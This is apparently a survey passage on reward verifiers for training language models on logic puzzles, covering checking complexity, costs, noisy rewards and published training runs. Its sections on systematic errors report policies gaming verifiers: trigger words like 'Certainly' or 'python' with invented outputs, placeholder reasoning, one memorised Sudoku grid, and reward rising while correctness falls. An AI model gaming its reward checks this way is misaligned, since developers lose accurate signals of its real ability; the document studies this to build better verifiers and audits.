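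Fortnow points out that whether P equals NP may not determine which problems can be solved in practice. The two might be equal through an algorithm too slow to use, or they might differ while existing solvers still handle the problems people care about well.

### Proving that a solution is the only one

Solving a puzzle doesn't show that its solution is unique. To prove uniqueness, a symbolic solver can search again with an added constraint that at least one cell must differ from the first solution. If an exhaustive search finds nothing, the first solution is the only one. A second valid grid would be a short proof that the solution isn't unique, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that can establish uniqueness for every puzzle that has only one solution.

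Having one solution sometimes makes it trivial to find another. If a map is coloured red, blue and green so that no neighbours match, swapping red and blue gives a different valid colouring. But deciding whether a map has a valid three-colouring is NP-complete.

Sudoku has no such shortcut in general. Yato and Seta studied what they call the another-solution problem, which is to find a second solution to a puzzle when one is already given. Their results for three puzzles, including Sudoku under its older name, Number Place, imply that even deciding whether another solution exists is NP-complete.

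The reason is easiest to see with true-or-false formulas. Take any formula $F$ with variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and suppose nobody knows whether it has a solution. Add one new variable $y$ and form

$$G = (y \wedge x_1 \wedge \dots \wedge x_n) \;\vee\; (\neg y \wedge F)$$

Setting every variable to true is an obvious solution of $G$. Any other solution must make $y$ false and satisfy $F$, so deciding whether $G$ has another solution is exactly as hard as deciding whether $F$ has any solution. Yato and Seta extend this result to puzzles by using translations that match up the solutions, as the Latin square example does.

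Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that, in the worst case, knowing that a puzzle has only one solution hardly makes it easier to solve. Their method reduces the number of solutions to a formula by adding random parity constraints. Each constraint applies to a random set of variables and requires, for instance, that an odd number of them be true. Any given solution satisfies each constraint with probability one half.

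Suppose a formula has 1,000 solutions. After 11 such constraints, the average number of solutions left is $1000/2^{11} \approx 0.49$, and exactly one is left at least about a quarter of the time. Nobody knows the number of solutions in advance, but a program can try every possible number of constraints and repeat with fresh random choices. A fast solver that worked only on formulas with at most one solution would soon receive a formula with exactly one, and a quick check would reject any wrong answers it gave on the others. This would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. Translations that preserve the number of solutions extend this conclusion to Sudokus with a unique solution.

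### Making puzzles without solving them

A generator can avoid solving its own problems by choosing the answer first. Zeng and colleagues' Sudoku generator, for example, hides cells of a finished grid. For their integration problems, the program creates a function and differentiates it, and the model has to recover the original, so the program never has to compute an integral.

Hiding cells doesn't prove that the solution is unique. Suppose two rows of a finished grid run through the same boxes, and in two columns from different boxes they contain these digits:

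| | Column 2 | Column 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Row 5 | 3 | 5 |

Swapping the 5s and 3s in these four cells leaves every row, column and box with the same digits. If the generator hides all four, the puzzle has at least two solutions. It also has at least two if the generator hides every copy of two digits, because swapping those digits throughout the grid gives another valid answer. A program can easily look for these patterns, but avoiding them doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

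A generator can produce a puzzle with a unique solution by hiding one cell at a time, running a symbolic solver after each step, and putting the digit back if the solver finds another solution. A 9×9 grid requires at most 81 tests. For very large grids, some tests for another solution may take too long, even though hiding the cells is still trivial.

To check that a knights and knaves puzzle has only one solution, the generator can try every assignment of roles, which means 256 assignments for eight people. Training requires a unique solution only if the verifier compares answers with a single reference solution.

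### Answers that are hard to check

How much easier checking is than solving depends on what the model has to answer. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To check a proposed group, a program looks up 44,850 pairs. If a model answers that no such group exists, the program has no comparable set of pairs to look up and may have to do a complete search.

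The model could supply a proof that there is no solution. SAT solvers can record their deductions in a log, and a simple program can check the log in time that depends on its length. But the log may be enormous. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the kind of reasoning behind most SAT solvers, needs exponentially many steps to show that $n+1$ pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only $n$ holes.

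A generator can also avoid this problem by building a contradiction into some puzzles and storing the label "no solution" with them. But if half the puzzles are unsolvable and the model only has to answer yes or no, guessing earns the reward half the time.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Given a table of which workers can do which jobs, a program can quickly find a way to give everyone a different job. The number of such assignments is the permanent of the table when it is written as a matrix of 0s and 1s. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that computing this number is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. A proposed total, such as 288, includes no evidence that a rule check could use to confirm it.

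In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that no formula-like procedure using only polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. The result does not show that counting is hard for ordinary programs, which Fortnow notes may be more powerful than such procedures.

Zeng and colleagues include counting problems in their training set. One is to count the orderings of a list that meet certain conditions on sorting. The verifier computes the correct number with a program of the kind written in programming competitions. Checking an answer to such a problem means solving it and comparing the results, which is practical only when an efficient program exists.

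Problems that ask for the best solution are hard to check for a similar reason. A program can easily check that a delivery route visits every city and add up its length, but neither step shows that no shorter route exists. The designer can store the best route that a solver found, or ask for any route below 500 kilometres. The distance limit is easy to check, but it may make the task easier.

Some puzzles have solutions that are too long to serve as certificates a program can check quickly. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. With 30 disks, the minimum is 1,073,741,823 moves, and a program that checks the full list has to read them all.

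Mating problems in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, raise a further difficulty because a solution must include a response to every defence. Yato, Seta and Ito (2005) proved in *Finding Yozume of Generalized Tsume-Shogi is Exptime-Complete* that finding an unintended second solution is EXPTIME-complete when the board can be any size. This means that no polynomial-time method exists, which has not been proved for NP-complete problems.

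### What a training run pays for, and when

Some computation is done once per puzzle, and some is repeated for every answer. The comparison below is for a language model trained on 9×9 Sudokus. The solver times and the range for sampling come from *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026), which argues for combining neural networks with symbolic solvers.

| Step | When it happens | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
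| Sampling an answer | every answer | seconds to minutes |
| Rule check | every answer | about 270 look-ups and comparisons |
| Reference match | every answer | at most 81 comparisons |
| Finding a solution to store | once per puzzle, unless the generator already has one | about 2.7 microseconds, or 42 for the hardest puzzles |
| Proving uniqueness | once per puzzle, if the verifier needs it | a further search |
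| Learned reward model | every answer, after training the model | one pass through a neural network |

If the policy samples 16 answers to one of the hardest puzzles, finding a reference solution adds less than 3 microseconds per answer. Even if proving uniqueness took ten times as long, the total would be tiny compared with the seconds the policy takes to write one answer. Generating many answers together on the same chip reduces the chip time per answer, but the difference is still very large. Zeng and colleagues note that generating answers is typically the bottleneck in this kind of training.

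Saving computing time is a poor reason to prefer a rule check to a reference match on 9×9 Sudoku, but it could matter for larger puzzles that take a symbolic solver minutes or hours.

A learned reward model needs much more computation per answer than a rule-based check. By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ operations for an answer of 2,000 tokens, roughly a hundred billion times as many steps as the Sudoku check. A reward model of the same size that reads the whole answer needs about as many operations as the policy used to write it. It takes less time, because it can process all the tokens in parallel while the policy produces them one at a time. A smaller reward model, or one that reads only the final answer, would need fewer operations.

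A learned model also needs training data before it can score anything. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many labelled examples are enough in an idealised case. The learner chooses from a finite set $H$ of possible verifiers, one of which is perfect, and sees reasoning labelled with its first mistake, if there is one. To have an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs no more than

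$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. With a million candidates and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$, that is about 1,840. The guarantee covers only new reasoning that resembles the training examples, and a real neural network has vastly more than a million possible settings. A Sudoku rule check needs no labelled examples because a programmer writes the rules directly.

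Reference answers can be expensive to produce for problems other than puzzles. Zeng and colleagues cite figures of roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours for building DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems. Puzzle generators avoid most of this expense, although someone has to write and test them.

### Easy for a program, hard for a network

Kong and colleagues chose Sudoku because they consider it easy to check but hard to solve. The solver times they cite suggest that this difference nearly disappears on 9×9 grids with a symbolic solver. An optimised program might take a sizeable fraction of a microsecond to check a grid, and the solver they cite takes only 2.7 microseconds to solve one. NP-completeness concerns how the work grows with grid size, so it can't show that any puzzle of a fixed size is hard.

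The same grids can be very hard for neural networks. Kong and colleagues report that SATNet's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 3.2% when the puzzles had 17 to 34 printed digits instead of 31 to 42. AKOrN, a later network, solved 89.5% of the harder set but needed 4,096 attempts per puzzle, with 128 internal steps each. Kong and colleagues estimate that this takes more than $10^8$ times as much computation as the symbolic solver uses on its hardest puzzles.

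NeurASP uses a neural network only to read images of the printed digits and leaves the puzzle to a symbolic solver. It needed 25 training examples, while a network that had to learn to solve the puzzles itself needed 216,000. The difference shows how little is left to learn once a program handles the rules. It doesn't show that one system learns better, because the two learn different tasks.

Kong and colleagues argue that better network designs alone can't close this gap without resolving P versus NP. That argument may apply to grids of unlimited size, but it can't explain failures on 9×9 puzzles, because a large enough network could in principle carry out a symbolic solver's steps on a grid of fixed size. The difficulty is finding such a network through training.

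Zeng and colleagues distinguish two advantages that a verifier can have over a language model. It may only have to check an answer that the model has to find, and it can run programs while the model has to work without them. Only the first advantage depends on the kind of gap that P versus NP describes. Zeng and colleagues also use sorting as a training task. Any computer can sort a list easily, but a language model can make mistakes when it writes out the sorted list itself, and a sorting program catches them.

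## What wrong rewards do to learning

A verifier that misjudges one answer in ten may only slow training, or it may ruin the policy, depending mostly on whether its mistakes follow a pattern the policy can learn. Researchers have analyzed random mistakes mathematically, and have tested both random and patterned mistakes by deliberately adding errors to a correct verifier.

### Random errors and the index J

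Let $r^*$ be the reward the designer intends, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the verifier actually gives. Gupta and Joshi describe the verifier's mistakes by a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$:

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

On average, a wrong answer earns $\rho^+$ and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$. One formula covers both cases:

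$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

$J$, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts answers at random.

If the policy solves a puzzle with probability $s$, the average reward in a large group is $\rho^+ + Js$. GRPO subtracts that average from each reward, which leaves

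$$(\rho^+ + J r^*) - (\rho^+ + J s) = J\,(r^* - s)$$

The separate $\rho^+$ term cancels because it raises the expected reward of every answer by the same amount. False positives still matter through $J$, which shrinks the whole signal. Take a policy that solves a puzzle a quarter of the time, and a verifier with $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, so that $J = 0.7$:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
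|---|---|---|
| Average reward, perfect verifier | 1 | 0 |
| After subtracting the group average of 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Average reward, faulty verifier | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| After subtracting the group average of 0.275 | +0.525 | −0.175 |

Both signals are 0.7 times their former size and still point the right way.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the faulty rewards. In the example, this gap falls from 2.31 to 1.57. Random errors do the most damage on hard puzzles. On a puzzle that the policy solves once in a hundred tries, the same error rates cut the gap from about 10 to 2.3, because rewarded wrong answers outnumber rewarded correct ones by twelve to one.

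The sign of $J$ predicts the direction of training. When $J$ is positive, training moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones. When it is zero, training has no systematic direction. When it is negative, wrong answers receive more reward than correct ones, and training makes them more common until they take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive $J$ change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. At $J = 0.5$, for instance, it would need roughly twice as many steps as with error-free rewards. With a KL penalty, however, the errors also affect where the policy ends up, because a weaker reward signal leaves it closer to its starting point.

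### Runs with flipped rewards

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and randomly changed the verdicts of the unit tests. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
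| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear. The claim about the end point is untested, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind. The two runs at $J = 0.3$ also differ, probably because they reward different mixes of correct and incorrect programs. If the verifier makes only false negatives, every rewarded program is correct, but if it makes only false positives, only about one in six is correct at the model's initial success rate.

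Flipping the rewards of a whole group does less harm than the error rate suggests. Swapping all the 1s and 0s in a group changes the sign of each advantage but not its size, so a 20% chance of a flip reduces the average advantage to 0.6 times its clean value. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped groups this way while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems. Late in training, the model's average score was within 1 percentage point of the clean run's at flip rates up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%.

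Flipping the rewards of individual answers at a rate of 10% hurt training more than flipping those of whole groups at the same rate, although most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. A likely reason is that only independent flips can reinforce wrong answers on problems the policy can't yet solve. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, a whole-group flip under a binary reward turns eight 0s into eight 1s, so the advantages stay at zero. With independent flips, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight wrong answers earns a reward, and if only one does, it gets the maximum advantage of +2.65.

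Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, had instead assumed that flipping the rewards for single answers hardly matters, so they flipped all the rewards for a question together. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with PPO, a relative of GRPO that uses a learned critic. With 40% of questions flipped, its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, against 75.9% without flips. At 50%, training collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

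Lv and colleagues think wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, which the flipped rewards still reinforce. To test this, they ignored correctness and rewarded phrases such as "we know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before answering.

Results from Qwen models on mathematics need careful interpretation. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a Qwen math model gained 15.8 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, 21.2 when only incorrect answers were rewarded, and 24.6 when correct answers were rewarded. Under the theory, random rewards should produce no gain and inverted rewards should produce a loss. If a model improves whatever the reward, its improvement under flipped rewards is little evidence of how much noise the method can tolerate.

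### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The derivation of $J$ uses one error rate for all wrong answers and another for all correct answers. This is valid only if errors are random, meaning that among correct answers, and among wrong ones, neither the puzzle nor the wording affects the chance of an error. A systematic error depends on some property of the puzzle or the answer, so the policy can change the error rate by changing what it writes.

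Suppose a programmer's Sudoku verifier checks the rows, columns and boxes but not whether the grid keeps the puzzle's printed digits. Early in training, the policy rarely writes a valid grid that contradicts those digits, so the measured $\rho^+$ is close to 0 and $J$ is close to 1. If the policy later memorises one valid grid and writes it for every puzzle, it earns full reward each time. $\rho^+$ is then 1 and $J$ is 0, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger, the property that causes it, often enough for training to reinforce it.

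Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, generated with Reasoning Gym, a library of tasks with automatic checks. In each run, they added one kind of error to a verifier that compares the final number with the right one. The table shows the share of new sums that each of two models solved after training.

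| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct verifier | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
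| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The policies changed their answers in ways that went beyond adding the trigger word. Under the "python" reward, they wrote a short program and then an invented output. Under the "Certainly" reward, they opened with the word and mostly went on to do the arithmetic. Once nearly every answer contained the trigger and earned a reward of 1, the advantages vanished and accuracy stopped improving. The plateau of 64.3% is less impressive than the comparison with 20.6% suggests, because the untrained Qwen model already solved 53.3% of the sums when it sampled its answers less randomly.

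To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They compute advantages from true correctness and average them over the answers that contain the trigger. A negative value means that those answers are worse than the rest. They then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

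| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign, but it was rarer, and the policy learned to solve the sums before the phrase could spread. Rarity can also make a trigger harmless in another model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier worked like a correct one.

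How often the verifier rewards an exploit also matters. When it rewarded "python" only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training ran only slightly behind the clean run. At 80%, the Qwen model first moved toward collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that quantity depends on true correctness and is the same at every reward rate. A simpler account is that a policy able to solve about 85% of the sums eventually gets more reward by solving them than by using a trick that is rewarded 50% or 80% of the time.

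A verifier with a low error rate at the start of training can still harm learning. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts near misses and restricted it to near misses on one side of the correct number. It then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives were much less harmful, even in extreme cases. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. Models can recover this way only if the verifier accepts correct answers in some form. If it rejects every answer to one type of puzzle, the policy can't learn that type from the reward.

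Egashira and colleagues also tried using the correct verifier on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to fix the runs that had plateaued, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which training raises the reward while making the answers worse. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers it accepts and $h$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $a(1-h)$, and it changes at the rate

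$$(1-h)\frac{da}{dt} - a\,\frac{dh}{dt}$$

Correctness falls if the acceptance rate $a$ rises but the loss from the growing share of errors among accepted answers, $a\,dh/dt$, is larger than the gain from higher acceptance. For example, if $a$ rises from 50% to 60% while the error share $h$ rises from 30% to 50%, the reward goes up but correctness drops from 35% to 30%.

When wrong answers are accepted, their share can grow during training. They contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so a larger share makes each update push harder towards them. The network's shared weights can also increase or reduce this share. For example, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. In a small simulated problem, Moya and colleagues found that correctness rose when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start,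 rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout the recorded period when 50% were wrong.

They also prove that a monitor can't detect the problem from the training record alone. The verifier would give the same rewards whichever of the accepted answers were wrong, so the prompts, answers, rewards and weights would also be the same. The monitor needs further information about correctness.

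Moya and colleagues get this information from audits, which establish whether an accepted answer is correct. Their correction computes the direction that makes the audited errors less likely, removes the part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate, and adds the remainder to the normal update. Acceptance keeps growing as before, so any probability the errors lose goes to correct answers. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the errors the policy produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the reward.

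The team tested the correction on a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the team audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them. The team had trained the model on examples that included the shortcut before the reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that the correction can work but doesn't measure how often a policy would find such a shortcut unaided.

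### False positives that did no measurable harm

All these experiments used planted errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a collection of programming problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass those tests every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems in two setups. One rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed a separate set of about 105 tests per problem.

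The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained with them was only 0.20 points worse on new problems. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set before running the experiment. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded false positives and found that about half were programs with real bugs, so the difference wasn't small because the extra tests were too strict.

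The untrained model already made these systematic errors, and their share of the rewards did not grow during training. One probable reason is that each wrong program passes the tests of only one problem, whereas "Certainly" earned a reward on every sum. Without a trick that worked across problems, training had little to reinforce. Two other small models gave similar results. However, all the main runs lasted only 400 steps, and larger models or longer training could still reinforce such errors.

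### What this predicts for rule checks and learned models

A rule check always scores the same answer the same way, so random flips are a poor model of its mistakes. If the program encodes all the rules and the parser works, both error rates are zero. If the program omits a rule, the harm depends on whether the policy can satisfy the remaining rules on many puzzles with one habit. A Sudoku check that ignores the printed digits allows this, because the policy can submit the same valid grid for every puzzle. A wrongly encoded statement in a single knights-and-knaves puzzle probably does not, and should do as little damage as Zhang's weak tests. If the parser rejects an unusual layout, the policy should learn to avoid that layout after some delay.

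A learned reward model also tends to repeat its mistakes, and it has no readable rules from which someone could list what triggers them. A phrase or style that raises its score may do so on almost any prompt, and repeated errors of this kind are the condition under which training can plateau or collapse. The model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to this risk, because training will move the policy towards whatever answers the model overrates.

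Plesner and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's ratings rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect programs. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in more than size.

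The mathematical results assume very small training steps, and Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier stays the same throughout. In practice, developers can change the verifier. For a logic puzzle, they can easily audit accepted answers with a second rule check, written by someone else from the puzzle's rules, and repair the verifier when the two checks disagree. Auditing a poem or an explanation usually requires a person's judgement.

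## Training runs on rule-checked puzzles

Researchers who train language models on logic puzzles usually use a verifier they believe is correct and compare the model's scores before and after training. The published runs cover anywhere from one kind of puzzle to 400 kinds of problem. One rewards the model for writing code that a symbolic solver can execute.

### One kind of puzzle

For *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven people. The reward is the sum of two scores:

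| What the program finds | Score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer in the required format | +1 |
| Any other format | −1 |
| Every role matches the stored solution | +2 |
| A readable answer with a mistake | −1.5 |
| No readable answer | −2 |

A correct answer in the right format therefore scores 3, and a wrong one in the same format scores −0.5. An answer with one wrong role out of seven loses the full 3.5 points, so there is no partial credit. Guessing still scores better than giving no answer. On a three-person puzzle, a random guess is right one time in eight and gets an average answer score of about −1.06, compared with −2 for no answer.

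The first versions of the format score were easy to exploit. The model skipped the reasoning section, put its reasoning inside the answer section, or guessed several times. Sometimes it filled the reasoning section with a copy of the question or the placeholder words "thinking process here". Xie and colleagues tightened the rules so that each tag had to appear exactly once and in order, the reasoning had to be genuine, and the conclusion had to be easy to extract. They call the result "nearly unhackable". A pattern search can enforce the order of the tags, but it can't check whether the reasoning between them led to the answer.

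After 3,600 training steps, average accuracy had risen from 19% to 89%.

| People in the puzzle | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (not in training) | 49% | 99% |
| 3 | 40% | 99% |
| 5 | 11% | 92% |
| 7 | 2% | 80% |
| 8 (not in training) | 1% | 67% |

The eight-person result is the most informative because the model never trained on puzzles of that size and a random guess has only a 1 in 256 chance of being right. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, had a lower average of 81% but solved 83% of the eight-person puzzles, so the small model did better only on smaller puzzles.

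Xie and colleagues also tested whether the model had memorised its training puzzles. They changed one person's statement in a puzzle, or reordered the statements, and computed

$$M = a\,(1 - c)$$

where $a$ is accuracy on the training puzzles and $c$ is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. A model with 90% accuracy that keeps 80% of its successes has a memorisation score of 0.18. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate the shortest correct answers that the original model had produced. Imitation raised test accuracy slightly and the memorisation score quickly. Reinforcement learning reached much higher test accuracy with little increase in memorisation, and sometimes a decrease.

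During the first 1,000 steps, the average answer grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens. The longer reasoning may not have caused the improvement. In another pair of runs, one model improved while its answers got slightly shorter, and the other's answers kept getting longer without any improvement. Those two runs used different settings and puzzle difficulties, so they show only that length and accuracy don't always increase together.

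The puzzle training also helped with competition mathematics. Xie and colleagues report improvements of 125% on problems from the AIME and 38% on problems from the AMC, two American school competitions. These are relative gains, so a 125% gain could be a rise from 4% to 9% or from 40% to 90%.

### Dozens of kinds of puzzle

Each new kind of puzzle needs its own verifier. *Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) includes a generator and a rule-based verifier for each of 36 tasks. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has verifiers for 35 tasks and generators for 33 of them.

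Liu and colleagues set the upper difficulty limit for each task at the hardest setting where DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini solved a puzzle at least once in ten tries, and they used weaker chat models to set the lower limit. The reward was 1 if both the format and the answer were right, and 0 otherwise. They used this reward to train two Qwen2.5 base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The table compares the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, with Qwen's own instruction-following version of the same base model.

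| Test | Base model | Qwen's instruction-following version | Base model after puzzle training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SynLogic puzzles | 1.6% | 12.0% | 52.9% |
| BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks | 3.3% | 17.5% | 25.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.5% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 45.0% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| MATH-500 | 68.6% | 82.2% | 82.0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the gains over the base model, such as 13.4 points on MATH-500. The instruction-following version gained as much without their puzzles, so much of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer questions in an orderly way. On AIME, the puzzle-trained model scored higher than both the base model and the instruction-following version. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter puzzle-trained model scored below its instruction-following counterpart on MATH-500 and BBEH.

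A second experiment isolates the effect of the puzzles much better. Liu and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter base model on mathematics and programming problems, once with 17,000 puzzles mixed in and once without, for the same number of steps.

| Test | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 18.5% | 28.6% |
| KOR-Bench, reasoning that needs little background knowledge | 58.6% | 65.0% |
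| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 39.5% | 40.7% |

The large gains are on reasoning tests, and SynLogic took some of its task types from two such tests, BBEH and KOR-Bench. No test question appeared in the training data, but the model had trained on similar ones. The AIME gain is about three more correct answers in 240 attempts, which could be chance. However, scores in mathematics and programming did not fall, even though the puzzles took up training steps that would have gone to those subjects.

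*Enigmata* is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high on puzzle benchmarks and also did well in mathematics. But according to the ByteDance Seed project page, the model first imitated good solutions to both mathematics problems and puzzles, and its reinforcement learning included AIME problems. It is therefore hard to tell from its mathematics scores how much the puzzles helped. Adding the puzzle data to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a 200-billion-parameter model, was a more relevant test, and it improved that model's results on AIME and GPQA Diamond.

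The verifiers in *Enigmata* also contained mistakes. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) repaired the collection before using it. Two verifiers had accepted only one stored solution although others were valid, and the crosswords contained made-up filler letters.

### Hundreds of kinds, with rising difficulty

Choosing a difficulty by hand for each of 400 kinds of problem is impractical, so Zeng and colleagues raise the difficulty automatically as the model improves. Every kind starts at its easiest level, and training uses only the four highest levels reached so far, so the easiest problems gradually drop out.

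They compared this method with fixed difficulty on two simple tasks, sorting and multiplication. When the fixed range was narrow and easy, the model mastered it, and learning stopped because every answer in each group was correct. When the range was very wide, most problems were far too hard to provide a learning signal. In a larger run with 256 kinds of problem, the highest difficulty level reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 depending on the kind, so no single setting would have suited them all.

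Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of problem and tested them on 50 other kinds. More variety gave better results for every model. Since a single generator can produce unlimited problems, the improvement must have come from variety, not the amount of data.

The main experiment started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained with RLVR for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, until it had nearly stopped improving. Training it for another 1,100 hours on the 400 kinds of problem raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points when the original training was continued for 3,600 hours instead.

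The comparison changes both the problems and how their difficulty is set. It also gives one model new problems while the other continues with problems it has largely exhausted, so a different new dataset might have helped too. Zeng and colleagues addressed this second concern by starting from a model that had not yet had this kind of training. In an otherwise identical setup, training on their problems gave scores about 2 points higher on average than training on DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems. Their 400 kinds of problems include sorting, calculus and competitive programming as well as logic puzzles, so the result supports training on varied, checkable problems in general.

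### Rewards for writing solver code

In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models to translate a puzzle into code, run the code on a symbolic solver, read the output and then answer. The puzzles come from SAT-Bench, in which a program generates a logical formula and a language model turns each clause into an everyday sentence. The question is always whether all the conditions can hold at once.

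Training had two stages. The model first imitated 1,260 worked examples that included solver code, then practised on 1,575 puzzles with this reward, in which $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number:

| What the program checks | Reward |
|---|---|
| The parser can find the final answer | 0.1 |
| The answer is correct | 1 |
| The answer is "I don't know" | 0 |
| The answer is wrong | $-1-\varepsilon$ |
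| The last piece of code runs and uses the assigned solver | 0.1 |
| The formula in that code is equivalent to the true one | 1 |

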